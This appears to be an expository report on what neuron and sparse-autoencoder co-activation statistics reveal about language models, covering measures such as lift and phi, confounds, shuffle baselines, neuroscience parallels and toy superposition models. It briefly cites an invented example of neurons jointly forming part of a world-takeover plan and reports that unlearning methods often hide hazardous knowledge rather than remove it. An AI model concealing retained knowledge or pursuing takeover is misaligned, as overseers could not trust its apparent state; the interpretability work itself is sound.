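# What Neuron Co-activation Statistics Show About What a Network Has Learned

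## Units, activations and three meanings of "learned"

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a passage of text, into an output by passing long lists of numbers through layers of simple arithmetic. Training adjusts the network's weights, often billions of them, until the outputs are good, and researchers then have to work out what the network has learned. One way to start is to collect co-activation statistics, which takes fairly little compute. Researchers run the network on a lot of text, record which of its internal units are active on each piece, and count how often two or more are active together.

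When two units are active together far more or far less often than their separate rates predict, the pattern seems meaningful, which raises the question of what the combination means. A second question is whether frequent activity, of one unit or of several at once, shows that the network has learned the thing the units appear to track. In Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, illustrated the first question with an extreme example in which a neuron that detects pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires with a neuron for socks. The pair is invented, but it shows why a list of what each unit does alone might leave something out.

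### What a neuron computes

Most of the networks in this line of research are transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, for each token. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. It starts as a fixed vector that represents the token, and each layer adds its output to it. Information passes between layers only through this stream. A layer reads from the stream by multiplying it by a set of weights and writes to it by adding a vector. After the last layer, one more multiplication turns the stream into a score for every possible next token.

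Attention layers, which move information from one token's stream to another's, alternate with MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, which work on each token separately. Each MLP layer has a hidden layer of neurons, typically four times as many as the stream has dimensions.

In older designs, a neuron has one reading vector and one output vector. It multiplies the stream's numbers by the weights in its reading vector and sums the results, which measures how strongly the stream points in that direction. A function called ReLU then replaces a negative sum with zero, and the result is the neuron's activation. The neuron multiplies its output vector by this activation and adds the product to the stream. The output vector is the same for every input, so only the activation varies. A neuron can write something different from what it reads. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons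 in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, give the example of a neuron that detects "Ireland" and writes "Dublin".

Many current models, among them the Llama, Gemma and OLMo families, use gated neurons, which have two reading vectors. In the common version, SwiGLU, a neuron with gate vector $w_{gate}$ and input vector $w_{in}$ computes from the stream $x$

$$a = \mathrm{Swish}(w_{gate} \cdot x) \times (w_{in} \cdot x), \qquad \mathrm{Swish}(z) = \frac{z}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

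and adds $a$ times its output vector to the stream. Swish behaves much like ReLU for large values of either sign, but for inputs a little below zero it dips slightly negative, to about −0.28 at the lowest. The second factor can take any value. So the activation can be positive or negative, and each sign can come about in two ways:

| Gate reading | Input reading | Activation | Effect on the stream |
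|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 11.8 | adds the output vector strongly |
| 4 | −3 | −11.8 | subtracts it strongly |
| −1 | 3 | −0.8 | subtracts it weakly |
| −1 | −3 | 0.8 | adds it weakly |

### When a neuron counts as firing

With ReLU, zero is a natural cut-off between inactive and active neurons. Swish almost never returns exactly zero, so in a gated network practically every neuron has a nonzero activation on every token, and "the neuron fired" has no definite meaning without a stated threshold.

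The choice of threshold matters a good deal. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a neuron for the Titanic that also activates weakly on sea voyages in general, steam engines and other technology of the era. Lowering the threshold broadens this neuron's apparent subject and gives it many more co-activation partners. Some researchers set the threshold as a percentile of each neuron's own activations. If a neuron counts as firing when its activation is in its top or bottom 3 percent, every neuron fires on 6 percent of tokens by definition, so comparing firing rates is uninformative.

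Some evidence indicates where a sensible threshold for "firing" lies. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) set the weakest 92.2 percent of the activations they were studying in one language model to zero on each pass. The model's loss, the standard measure of how far off its predictions are, rose by only 2.9 percent. Most of a neuron's influence on later layers came from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd. But the 92.2 percent figure does not carry over well to other models. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep per token to hold the rise in loss to the same 2.9 percent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 neurons to about 286,000. If all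 of those 286,000 count as "firing", a single token yields about 41 billion co-active pairs, most of which can hardly mean anything in particular.

Negative activations need as much care as weak ones. In *GLUScope*, Gerstner and Schütze (2026) examined a neuron in the final layer of OLMo-7B whose output vector is close to the word "again". From its weights they expected mostly positive activations, but 67.7 percent of its activations combined a positive gate reading with a negative input reading, so the neuron was suppressing "again". The clearest pattern appeared in the 17.34 percent of cases where both readings were negative and their product was therefore positive. The strongest of these activations often came where "again" was a plausible next word, for instance on "once". A tool that kept only the largest positive activations would have missed this pattern. A threshold on size alone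 might also have missed it, since the gate's factor in such cases never exceeds 0.28 in magnitude.

What makes a neuron fire is also different from its contribution, meaning what it adds to later computation, and a co-activation count records only the firing. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in a Llama model that pushes the output towards "John" for a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The two inputs have almost nothing in common except the answer. The neuron does this through negative activations, which subtract its output vector, and an automated description of when it fires does not mention John.

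### Sparse autoencoders and their latents

Many neurons respond to inputs with no obvious connection. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A common explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features (properties of the input) than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly. The overlap does little harm when features are rare, because two that would interfere seldom occur in the same input.

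If that is right, combinations of neurons matter more than individual neurons. The Astral Codex Ten post *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives a toy example in which neurons 1 and 2 together mean cat, 1 and 3 mean chair, and 2 and 3 mean bread, but no neuron means anything by itself. The small model that Bricken and colleagues studied has 512 neurons in its hidden layer, which makes 130,816 possible pairs, not counting triples.

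They searched for these combinations by training a second model, a sparse autoencoder, on the layer's activations. Its encoder turns the 512 activations into a list of numbers called latents. Its decoder then approximates the original 512 numbers by adding up directions, one for each latent, in proportion to the latent's value. Training penalises both errors in the rebuilt numbers and the total activity of the latents. The second penalty forces most latents to zero on any given input. The autoencoders in this work had between 512 and 131,072 latents and were trained on 8 billion recorded activation vectors.

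Bricken and colleagues, like much of the literature, call the entries "features". This report calls the unit a "latent" and the property a "feature", because a latent may track its supposed property badly. These latents are convenient for counting because they pass through a ReLU and are often exactly zero. But unlike neurons, they come from an autoencoder trained with a penalty for having many active at once, so how often two of them fire together depends partly on the strength of that penalty, and only partly on the network under study.

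Researchers dispute how much of this machinery language models require. Cammarata argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the best-known mixed neurons, and estimates that in one current model about 90 percent of neuron "poles" (the positive and negative sides of a neuron, counted separately) have one main function. Researchers therefore compute co-activation statistics on both neurons and latents, and a result for latents need not hold for neurons.

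### Active together, belong together

The idea that joint activity marks a functional group predates these networks. In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that when one brain cell repeatedly helps to make another fire, the connection between them grows stronger, and that cells with a history of joint activity therefore come to work as a group, called a cell assembly. Physiologists could not watch an assembly form, but they could record several cells at once. Laskey and Martignon (2013) explain in *Bayesian Learning of Loglinear Models for Neural Connectivity* that near-simultaneous firing became an influential working definition of the assembly. The definition was physically plausible because two cells that both feed a third affect it much more when their signals arrive together.

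Their own method compares observed firing patterns with those that independent cells would produce, to identify groups of any size that depart from independence. They used it on recordings from the visual cortex of a rhesus monkey and found different patterns of interaction in two states of attention. They also note that when three or more cells fire together more often than their pairwise links would predict, the cells may simply share a common input.

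Laskey and Martignon's method extends the Boltzmann machine, an early artificial network of on-off units. Hebb's idea holds almost literally in this machine, which learns from joint activity. Its training rule strengthens the connection between two units when they are active together more often in the presence of data than when the machine runs freely.

In a transformer, neurons in the same MLP layer have no connections to each other, so firing together cannot strengthen a link between them. Training changes each weight according to its effect on prediction error, and the usual objective has no term for co-activation. Part of the older reasoning still applies, because two neurons that write to the residual stream at the same token add their outputs, and the sum may push a later neuron over its threshold when neither output would have done so alone. But two neurons may also fire together because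 both respond to the same feature, or because they respond to different features that often occur in the same texts.

Researchers still find the idea useful. *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features* (2025) describes a method that factorises a layer's activations into sparse combinations of co-activated neurons, and applies it to Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and GPT-2. The resulting groups steered the models' outputs better than sparse autoencoder latents did, and some combinations of neurons recurred across related concepts. The steering results make this persuasive because they test whether groups identified from joint activity affect what the model does.

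### Present, used, known

People mean different things when they say that a network "has learned" something. *Towards Monosemanticity* lists showing that a network has learned a property of its data separately from showing that it uses the property to produce a given output. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* similarly criticizes the conflation of three criteria for single units: firing on a coherent set of inputs, reliably detecting a concept and playing one causal role. A unit can meet one of these and fail another. For co-activation, it helps to separate three claims, which can all be illustrated with the example of a capital city.

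Suppose a language model receives the words "The capital of Ireland is". A unit that fires on text about Ireland and a unit that fires on text about capitals are both active. Over a large body of text, the two fire together many times more often than they would by chance.

The weakest claim is that the information is present in the activations, meaning that someone who saw only those numbers could recover it. The two units support this claim for the topics "Ireland" and "capital", but both topics are already in the words of the prompt. The co-activation count doesn't show whether "Dublin" is present, because a network that finished the sentence with "Cork" could produce the same count. To find out, researchers would typically train a simple classifier to identify the right city from the activations.

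A stronger claim is that the network uses the information, so that its output would change if the information were missing or different. *Anthropic decoded the vectors Claude uses to represent abstract concepts* (Lee, 2024) describes an example. Subtracting the vector for France from the vector for Paris and adding the vector for Italy gives a vector for Rome, and researchers showed that GPT-2 answers questions about capitals by this mechanism. The two Irish units can be tested by ablation, which means switching them off, separately and together, to see whether "Dublin" becomes less likely. If nothing changes, the result is hard to interpret, because Shone and Dunlap found that many neurons usually have to be changed before a model gets a fact wrong. A unit can therefore take part in recalling a fact even if the model still gets the fact right without it.

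The strongest claim is that the network knows that Dublin is the capital of Ireland, meaning that its behaviour reliably reflects this fact across rephrasings and new cases. It should answer correctly when the question is in Spanish or asks for the seat of the Irish government, and it should place a fictional ambassador to Ireland in Dublin. A model that had only memorised one sentence would complete the original prompt, but it could fail all the other tests even if both units fired and contributed to the answer.

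Knowledge in this sense requires the other two, at least for the network as a whole, because if the prompt does not contain the answer, the network has to produce it somewhere in its activations and use it. No particular pair of units has to be involved. Presence also does not guarantee knowledge. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tests methods of "unlearning", further training meant to make a model forget hazardous material. Most of the methods tested appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, so a model can fail questions about facts that it still contains.

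## How co-activation is measured and when it counts as unusual

To say that two units fire together "more often than chance", researchers need a figure for chance. The usual one is the number of joint firings that would occur if the units fired independently. Suppose that a model reads 1,000,000 tokens, unit A fires on 20,000 of them, unit B fires on 10,000, and both fire on 1,200. That fixes every cell of a two-by-two table:

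| | B fires | B silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fires | 1,200 | 18,800 | 20,000 |
| A silent | 8,800 | 971,200 | 980,000 |
| Total | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |

### From counts to measures

B fires on 1 percent of all tokens. If A made no difference, B would also fire on 1 percent of A's 20,000 tokens, which is 200. This is the expected count. Writing $n_A$ and $n_B$ for the two units' firings, $n_{AB}$ for the joint firings and $N$ for the number of tokens,

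$$E = \frac{n_A\, n_B}{N}, \qquad \text{lift} = \frac{n_{AB}}{E}, \qquad \text{PMI} = \log \frac{n_{AB}}{E}$$

The lift here is 1,200 / 200 = 6. Its logarithm, the pointwise mutual information (PMI), is about 1.79 with natural logarithms. Taking the logarithm puts surpluses and deficits on the same scale, so a pair that fires together one-sixth as often as expected has a PMI of about −1.79. A pair that never fires together has a lift of 0 and a PMI of minus infinity.

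Two other common measures are Jaccard similarity and the phi coefficient. Jaccard similarity is the share of tokens with both units firing, out of all tokens with at least one firing:

$$J = \frac{n_{AB}}{n_A + n_B - n_{AB}} = \frac{1{,}200}{28{,}800} \approx 0.042$$

Phi is the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to two on-off variables:

$$\phi = \frac{1{,}200 \times 971{,}200 - 18{,}800 \times 8{,}800}{\sqrt{20{,}000 \times 980{,}000 \times 10{,}000 \times 990{,}000}} \approx 0.072$$

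*The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud et al., 2025) tried both of these measures and three others on autoencoder latents. One of the three, the simple matching coefficient, is the share of tokens on which two units are either both active or both inactive. For A and B it is 0.9724, and it would be 0.9704 if they were independent. The two values are close because almost all the agreement between rare units comes from tokens on which both are inactive.

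The measures can rank pairs in different orders. Jaccard similarity does not correct for chance, so two units that fire independently, each on half of all tokens, score 0.33. That is eight times the score for A and B, even though the independent units have a lift of only 1. Phi is zero for independent units, but otherwise it depends on how often the units fire. If a random half of each unit's firings dropped out, A would fire 10,000 times, B 5,000 times and both about 300 times, compared with the 50 expected by chance. The lift would still be 6, but phi would fall to 0.036.

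Changes in firing rate alone can change phi unless the units fire independently of each other. *MetaSAEs* (2026), which uses phi to judge whether a new training method produces latents that are harder to break into parts, argues that such changes never affect phi. This mistake doesn't invalidate the paper's comparison, because both autoencoders had the same average number of active latents per token and similar distributions of firing rates.

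### When the mix of texts produces the surplus

Now suppose that 100,000 of the million tokens are computer code. A fires on 20 percent of the code tokens and nowhere else. B fires on 6 percent of the code tokens, and its other 4,000 firings are scattered through the rest of the text.

Within code, A fires 20,000 times and B 6,000 times, so independence predicts 20,000 × 6,000 / 100,000 = 1,200 joint firings, which is exactly the number observed. Knowing that A fired on code therefore doesn't help predict whether B did. The whole surplus comes from pooling code with text in which A never fires.

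The lift of 6 still correctly describes the million tokens, and it reflects both units' preference for code. But it isn't evidence that A and B are more closely related than any other two units that favour code.

The remedy is to stratify, which means working out the expected count separately for each type of text and adding up the results:

$$E_{\text{strat}} = \sum_s \frac{n_{A,s}\, n_{B,s}}{N_s}$$

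For A and B this gives 1,200 from code and 0 from everything else, so the stratified lift is 1. Choosing the strata is difficult. "Code" is an easy label to get, but a surplus could also come from legal boilerplate or one website's page layout. Strata can also be too fine. If every stratum were a single repeated phrase, each unit would fire on all of a stratum's tokens or none of them, and every stratified lift would be 1. A stratified lift of 1 also doesn't show that the joint firings have no effect, since both units still add their outputs to the stream on those 1,200 tokens.

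Lift also depends on how close together two latents must fire to count as co-occurring. Li and colleagues counted two latents if both fired anywhere in the same block of 256 tokens, because they wanted latents that belong to the same kind of document. By that measure, practically every block of code contains both A and B. If B's other firings are spread evenly, B also fires in about 68 percent of the remaining blocks, and the lift drops from 6 to about 1.4. Lifts from studies with different windows are therefore not comparable.

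### Rare units, many pairs and runs of tokens

Very high lifts often come from only a few events. Two units that each fire on 10 of the million tokens would be expected to fire together 0.0001 times by chance. If they fire together once, their lift is 10,000. Switching measures does not help much, because Jaccard similarity (0.053) and phi (0.10) also rank this pair above A and B, which fired together 1,200 times.

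Such accidents are bound to happen when there are enough pairs. An autoencoder with 16,384 latents, a common size, has 134,209,536 pairs and about 733 billion triples. If all its latents were as rare as these two, about 13,400 pairs would coincide at least once by chance. A test that wrongly flags 5 percent of unrelated pairs would wrongly flag up to 6.7 million pairs.

The bluntest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5 percent threshold by the number of tests, so a pair counts as unusual only if chance would produce its count less than about 4 times in 10 billion. A pair expected to fire together 200 times can pass with fewer than 300 joint firings, a lift below 1.5. The two rare units would pass with three joint firings. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is more lenient because it limits the expected share of false findings among the pairs that researchers report. With that limit set at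 5 percent, a list of a million pairs can still include 50,000 false ones.

Both corrections depend on accurate probabilities, but the simple calculation treats every token as an independent sample. Neighbouring tokens are not independent, because a unit that fires on Korean text tends to keep firing until the Korean stops. Suppose that two units always fire in runs that fill whole passages of 20 tokens. They are expected to fire together on 200 tokens, or 10 passages, but actually do so on 300 tokens, or 15 passages. If all tokens were independent, a surplus that large would occur by chance about 3 times in 100 billion. When passages are counted instead, the probability is about 8 percent. Shahi, van Vreeswijk and Pipa (2016), in *Serial Spike Time Correlations Affect Probability Distribution of Joint Spike Events*, raise the same objection to tests on brain cells, which fire in bursts and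 need a short rest after each spike.

Requiring a minimum count removes pairs that fired together only once. The minimum works better on documents than on tokens, because three joint firings may all come from one copied sentence. Deficits need a minimum on the expected count instead. If two independent units are expected to fire together twice, they will have no joint firings about 14 percent of the time, so a count of zero is not evidence of a real deficit. For a count of zero to pass the Bonferroni correction for 134 million pairs, the expected count must be at least 22. If each unit fires on one token in a thousand, that takes about 22 million tokens.

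Researchers can also choose unusual pairs on one set of documents and measure their lift on another. The two rare units would almost certainly not activate together again. But held-out data does not protect against the code problem, because a second sample with the same mix of texts would again give A and B a lift of 6.

### Unitary events and shared excitability

Neuroscientists faced these problems when they began recording many cells at once. Grün, Diesmann and Aertsen (2001) describe one solution in full in *Unitary Events in Multiple Single-Neuron Spiking Activity*. They divide a recording into bins a few milliseconds long and mark each cell as 1 if it spiked in the bin and 0 if it did not. With $N$ cells, each bin shows one of $2^N$ patterns. The expected count for a pattern is the number of bins multiplied by each cell's probability of firing or staying silent, whichever it does in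 that pattern.

The next step is to find the probability of getting the observed count or a larger one by chance. For rare patterns, the counts roughly follow a Poisson distribution, which gives this probability, called the "joint-p-value".

$$\Psi = \sum_{n = n_{\text{obs}}}^{\infty} \frac{E^n e^{-E}}{n!}$$

In their example, a pattern with an expected count of 15 occurs 25 times, and $\Psi$ is 0.0112. They convert this into a "joint-surprise", $S = \log_{10}\frac{1-\Psi}{\Psi}$, which comes to 1.95. Surprise is near zero when the count is at chance level and negative when there are fewer coincidences than expected. Patterns whose surprise exceeds a chosen threshold are called unitary events.

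Surprise measures the strength of the evidence against independence, so it can grow with the amount of data even when the lift stays the same. The lift in this example is only 1.67. If the recording were ten times as long, with 250 coincidences against an expected 150, the lift would be the same but the surprise would be about 13. With billions of tokens, the evidence can be overwhelming even for a lift of 1.01. The threshold for surprise also has to allow for the number of patterns tested. One coincidence between the two rare units above has a surprise of 4, twice that of the 25 coincidences, and a test of many patterns is likely to turn up some coincidences like it by chance.

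Firing rates drift during an experiment, so Grün and colleagues stratify by time: they calculate expected counts within short windows, typically 100 milliseconds, and combine the same window across repeated trials. They point to earlier recordings from monkey motor cortex in which cells synchronised while the animal was expecting a stimulus. The cells' firing rates did not change, so drifting rates are an unlikely explanation for the synchrony.

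Cleaning the data can also shift the baseline. *The effect of data preprocessing on spike correlation analysis results* describes a simulation of 100 independent cells. Deleting every spike that coincided with another, as a researcher might do to remove electrical artefacts, pushed the average surprise below zero. Language models have artefacts too. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom looked for clusters of co-occurring latents and found that activity on the marker that opens each text in Gemma 2 caused strong co-occurrence. In a million tokens divided into texts of 1,000, two latents that fire on every such marker and nowhere else would fire together on 1,000 tokens, compared with 1 expected if they were independent. Clarke and colleagues left these markers out of both the single and the joint counts, which keeps the baseline consistent.

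*Correlations Without Synchrony* (Brody, 1999) warns that two cells' spikes can be correlated even when the cells are not synchronising them. Neuroscientists commonly show an animal the same stimulus many times and count how often two cells spike at nearly the same moment. Some coincidences occur only because both cells respond to the stimulus, so the standard correction subtracts the number expected from each cell's average response. Many researchers took any remaining peak in the corrected counts as a sign of synchrony.

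Brody simulated pairs of cells that fired independently within each of 200 trials. On each trial, Brody multiplied both cells' responses to the stimulus by the same random number, as if the animal were more alert on some trials than on others. A clear peak remained after the correction. A peak also remained in another simulation, where both cells' responses started slightly early or slightly late together. The correction failed because it uses averages over trials, and averaging removes the changes that the cells share from one trial to the next.

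If documents take the place of trials, the argument carries over to text. Suppose that two units fire independently within every document, at rates $r_A$ and $r_B$ that differ from one document to the next. With documents of equal length,

$$\text{lift} = 1 + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(r_A, r_B)}{\bar r_A\, \bar r_B}$$

where the bars are averages over documents. For the code example, the covariance is 0.001 and the product of the averages is 0.0002, which gives 1 + 5 = 6. So the code example is a case of Brody's argument, with subject matter playing the part of alertness.

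Brody also suggests checking each cell's correlation with itself at other moments. This looks much like its correlation with the other cell when excitability or timing varies across trials, but in simple cases it is flat when individual spikes are synchronised. A similar check for text compares A's firing with B's firing 50 tokens later. If code comes in long stretches, the lift at that distance will also be close to 6, which points to a shared subject. A surplus that exists only on the same token needs a more specific explanation. A companion paper, *Disambiguating Different Covariation Types* (Brody, 1999), estimates how much of a peak shared excitability explains, so that researchers can subtract it.

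### Choosing a shuffle

When no formula gives the right expected count, researchers can make their own null model by scrambling the data and counting again, usually thousands of times. Everything then depends on what the scrambling leaves intact. For A and B, four ways of shuffling B's record give two very different answers:

| Shuffle | What it preserves | Expected joint firings |
|---|---|---|
| Put all tokens in random order | B's overall firing rate | 200 |
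| Swap whole documents of equal length | Firing rate and runs of firing | 200, with a wider spread |
| Swap documents only within a type of text | Firing rate, runs and the link to code | 1,200 |
| Rotate B's record within each document by a random distance | B's count in every document and nearly all its runs | About 1,200 |

*Comparing Surrogates to Evaluate Precisely Timed Higher-Order Spike Correlations* (Stella, Bouss and colleagues, 2022) compared six methods, and one that did well resembles the last method described above. It moves a cell's whole spike train in each trial by one random amount, which changes only the alignment with other cells, not the spacing between spikes. The most popular method, which moves each spike separately, pushed some spikes into the same bin, where the analysis counted them as one. The shuffled data therefore had fewer spikes and fewer coincidences than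 the real data, so ordinary patterns in the real data came out as significant. Checking that a shuffle leaves every unit's firing count unchanged is easy and would have caught this.

*Beyond Token Scale* (2026) uses shuffling to measure how much latent activity persists within a document. For each latent, it takes the share of adjacent chunk pairs from the same document in which the latent fires in both chunks, and subtracts the share for length-matched pairs from different documents. It calls the average difference "PersistenceLift", although "lift" usually means a ratio. A high value would be a direct sign that neighbouring chunks are not independent samples.

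A result can far exceed what a null model predicts and still leave the interesting question unanswered. Li and colleagues grouped latents by co-occurrence and separately by the directions of their decoder vectors, then measured how well the two groupings agreed. The agreement was 954 standard deviations above what they got after randomly relabelling one of the groupings. This rules out co-occurrence and direction being unrelated, which is what they set out to test. But the test can't distinguish latents that work together from latents that are merely active in the same kind of document, because random relabelling destroys both relationships.

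### Groups larger than two

For groups of more than two units, independence is usually too weak a baseline. In *Weak pairwise correlations imply strongly correlated network states in a neural population*, Schneidman, Berry and colleagues recorded 40 cells from a salamander's retina while it responded to films of natural scenes. Most pairs were weakly correlated, with 90 percent of the coefficients between −0.02 and 0.1. Yet ten cells fired within the same 20 milliseconds several times a minute, whereas independent cells would have done so about once every three weeks.

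That looks like proof that large groups of cells coordinate. To test it, Schneidman and colleagues built a model that reproduces each cell's firing rate and each pair's correlation but is otherwise as random as possible. Such a maximum-entropy model has the form

$$P(\sigma) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\Big(\sum_i h_i \sigma_i + \sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\,\sigma_i \sigma_j\Big)$$

Here $\sigma_i$ is +1 if cell $i$ fires and −1 if it is silent. The number $h_i$ sets how readily the cell fires, the coupling $J_{ij}$ sets how strongly two cells tend to be in the same state, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the Ising model, which physicists use to describe magnetism. For ten cells it has 55 adjustable numbers, while specifying the probability of each of the 1,024 possible patterns separately takes 1,023.

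The pairwise model captured about 90 percent of the total correlation in groups of ten cells, with correlation measured by how much it reduces the entropy of the patterns. Many weak pairwise correlations had added up to the group events. So a large lift for a group of units, measured against independence, does not show that the group has any structure beyond its pairwise correlations. But Tkačik, Marre and colleagues (2014), in *Searching for Collective Behavior in a Large Network of Sensory Neurons*, found that pairwise interactions alone were no longer enough for groups of 40 or more retinal cells.

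In principle, a group can also be unusual when none of its pairs is. Suppose A and B each fire independently on half of all tokens, and a third unit, C, fires exactly when A and B are in the same state. Every pair has a lift of 1, but all three fire together on a quarter of tokens, when independence predicts an eighth. Laskey and Martignon similarly define a higher-order interaction as joint firing above or below what the smaller groupings predict. To avoid a separate significance test for each group, they give every possible group a 10 percent prior chance of interacting and update it on the data. Even five units allow about 4 billion combinations of interacting groups, so Laskey and Martignon have to sample them. In *Statistical evaluation of synchronous spike patterns extracted by frequent item set mining*, Torre, Picado-Muiño and colleagues (2013) instead reduce the number of tests by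 pooling all patterns with the same size and number of occurrences, and testing whether chance would produce any such pattern.

A shared cause can also make these tests misleading. In the earlier example of a million tokens, A fires on 20 percent of the code tokens and B on 6 percent. Suppose a third unit, C, fires only on code, on 10 percent of those tokens. If all three fire independently within code, they coincide on 100,000 × 0.2 × 0.06 × 0.1 = 120 tokens. Full independence predicts only 2, so the units appear to fire together 60 times too often. A pairwise maximum-entropy model fitted to the same counts predicts about 330, so by that measure they fire together only about a third as often as expected. An analyst could report a three-way attraction or a three-way repulsion, depending on the baseline, when both results arise only because some of the text is code.

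This is a known effect in neuroscience. *An analytically tractable model of neural population activity* (2010) shows that a simple model in which cells share an input can reproduce the kinds of higher-order correlation found in recordings. In *Statistical mechanics for networks of real neurons*, Meshulam and Bialek (2024) review two decades of maximum-entropy models and ask whether a few hidden variables could explain the same patterns.

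Couplings remove some indirect correlations. In one group of retinal cells, Schneidman and colleagues found two cells that had almost no direct coupling (−0.02) but whose firing was correlated (0.11), because both were strongly coupled to a third. In another group, two cells had a positive coupling but no visible correlation, because a third cell had opposite effects on them.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, apply the same model to autoencoder latents. They wanted to distinguish latents that jointly represent one continuous property, such as temperature or colour, from latents whose subjects merely tend to appear together. They compared five measures on nine latents from Llama 3.1, three each for colours, days of the week and temperature. The two clearest groupings came from couplings and from conditional co-activation, which is the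 probability that one latent fires given that another does. Couplings therefore had no obvious advantage over the simpler measure on this small test.

A coupling is adjusted only for the other units in the model. The coupling between A and B stays positive unless researchers include a unit that fires on every code token and nowhere else. Including that unit removes the coupling, because A and B are independent within code.

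## What theory and toy models say about unusual combinations

Every measure so far depends on a unit's firing accurately reflecting whether its feature is present. That assumption can fail when a network stores more features than it has dimensions, and it fails most on combinations of features that were rare in training. This is hard to check in a language model because nobody has a list of its true features, so researchers build toy models, which are small networks trained on artificial data whose features the researchers chose.

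Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, gave a network a list $x$ of $n$ feature values, most of them zero on any given input. The network had to squeeze the list into a smaller number $m$ of hidden values $h$ and then rebuild it:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^T h + b)$$

Each column of $W$ is the direction that represents one feature. The model uses the same directions to recover the features, and the bias $b$ shifts each recovered value up or down. Storing more than $m$ features never helps without the ReLU, but a model trained with the ReLU stores more than $m$ when the features are rare enough.

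### Two features on one number

In the smallest case, the network stores two features in a single number. Training can result in feature 1 making the number positive and feature 2 making it negative. ReLU then recovers each feature without error, as long as only one is present. If both are present at equal strength, they cancel, and the network's reconstruction contains neither.

Whether storing both features is worthwhile depends on how often they coincide. Suppose each feature is either absent or present at strength 1, and each is present on 5 percent of inputs, independently of the other. If a network stores only feature 1, its best constant output for feature 2 is the average, 0.05, which gives a mean squared error of 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. A network that stores both makes errors only on the 0.25 percent of inputs where they coincide. The squared error on each of those inputs is 2, so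 the mean squared error is 0.005, about a tenth as much.

If the features occur together more often than chance predicts, the loss from sharing a dimension rises in proportion to their lift. At a lift of 9.5, it equals the loss from leaving feature 2 out altogether. Features can therefore share a dimension with little loss when their lift in the training data is low, and that loss falls on the few inputs where they appear together. Elhage and colleagues varied the rarity and importance of the second feature and found that the best arrangement changes abruptly, as in a phase change.

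### The pentagon

Five features in two dimensions make a richer case. When all five were equally important and each was active on 5 percent of inputs, Elhage and colleagues found that the trained directions formed a regular pentagon, 72 degrees apart. They also define the fraction of a dimension that a feature gets:

$$D_i = \frac{\lVert W_i \rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat W_i \cdot W_j)^2}$$

Here $W_i$ is the feature's direction and $\hat W_i$ is the same direction scaled to length 1. A feature with a dimension to itself scores 1, each of two opposite features scores 1/2, and each corner of the pentagon scores 2/5.

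Take the five directions to have length 1. The overlap between two of them is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0.309 for neighbours and −0.809 for features two steps apart. A linear readout of a feature adds up its overlaps with everything that is active. With the features numbered 1 to 5 around the pentagon, simple arithmetic gives these readings:

| Active features | Linear readout of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | With a bias and ReLU |
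|---|---|---|
| 1 alone | 1, 0.309, −0.809, −0.809, 0.309 | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.309, 1.309, −0.5, −1.618, −0.5 | 1.447, 1.447, 0, 0, 0 |
| 2 and 5 | 0.618, 0.191, −0.5, −0.5, 0.191 | 0.447, 0, 0, 0, 0 |

Features 2 and 5 are the two neighbours of feature 1. When only features 2 and 5 are active, the linear readout gives 0.618 for feature 1 and only 0.191 for each of features 2 and 5. The directions of 2 and 5 add up to 0.618 times the direction of 1. The hidden layer therefore holds the same two numbers as it would if feature 1 were active alone at strength 0.618, and no later step that uses only those numbers can distinguish the two cases.

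A bias and a ReLU help a great deal when only one feature is active. The ReLU removes all negative readings, a negative bias removes small positive ones, and longer directions make up for the strength that the bias takes away. The trained pentagons have slightly negative biases and lengthened directions. The right-hand column of the table uses a stronger version, with a bias of −0.447 and a squared length of 1.447, which makes the reading of a lone feature at full strength perfect. Weaker features read too low, with one at strength 0.5 reading as 0.276 and any below 0.309 reading as zero.

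The correction makes the readout worse when features 2 and 5 are active together. Both now read as zero, and only feature 1, which is absent, registers. This error adds little to the training loss because such inputs are rare. If each feature is active on 5 percent of inputs, exactly one is active on about 20 percent of inputs and exactly two on about 2 percent. Half of those pairs are neighbours, which the readout identifies correctly but with values that are too high.

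Co-activation counts for these readouts would misrepresent the data. The five features are independent, so every pair has a true lift of 1. If a readout counts as firing whenever it is above zero, neighbouring readouts have a lift of 1.09 and readouts two steps apart have a lift of 0.05. In a million inputs, features 2 and 5 coincide 2,500 times, but their readouts fire together only about 113 times, entirely because of where training placed the directions.

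A two-dimensional toy model exaggerates the problem. In a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by about 1/√4,096, or 0.016, so two active features would disturb the reading of a third by only about 0.02. A hundred active features would typically disturb it by about 0.16. An unusual pair would therefore do little harm by itself, but an unusual combination of many features might do a good deal. These estimates assume that directions are random, which isn't true of the directions a network learns in training.

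### Where training puts correlated features

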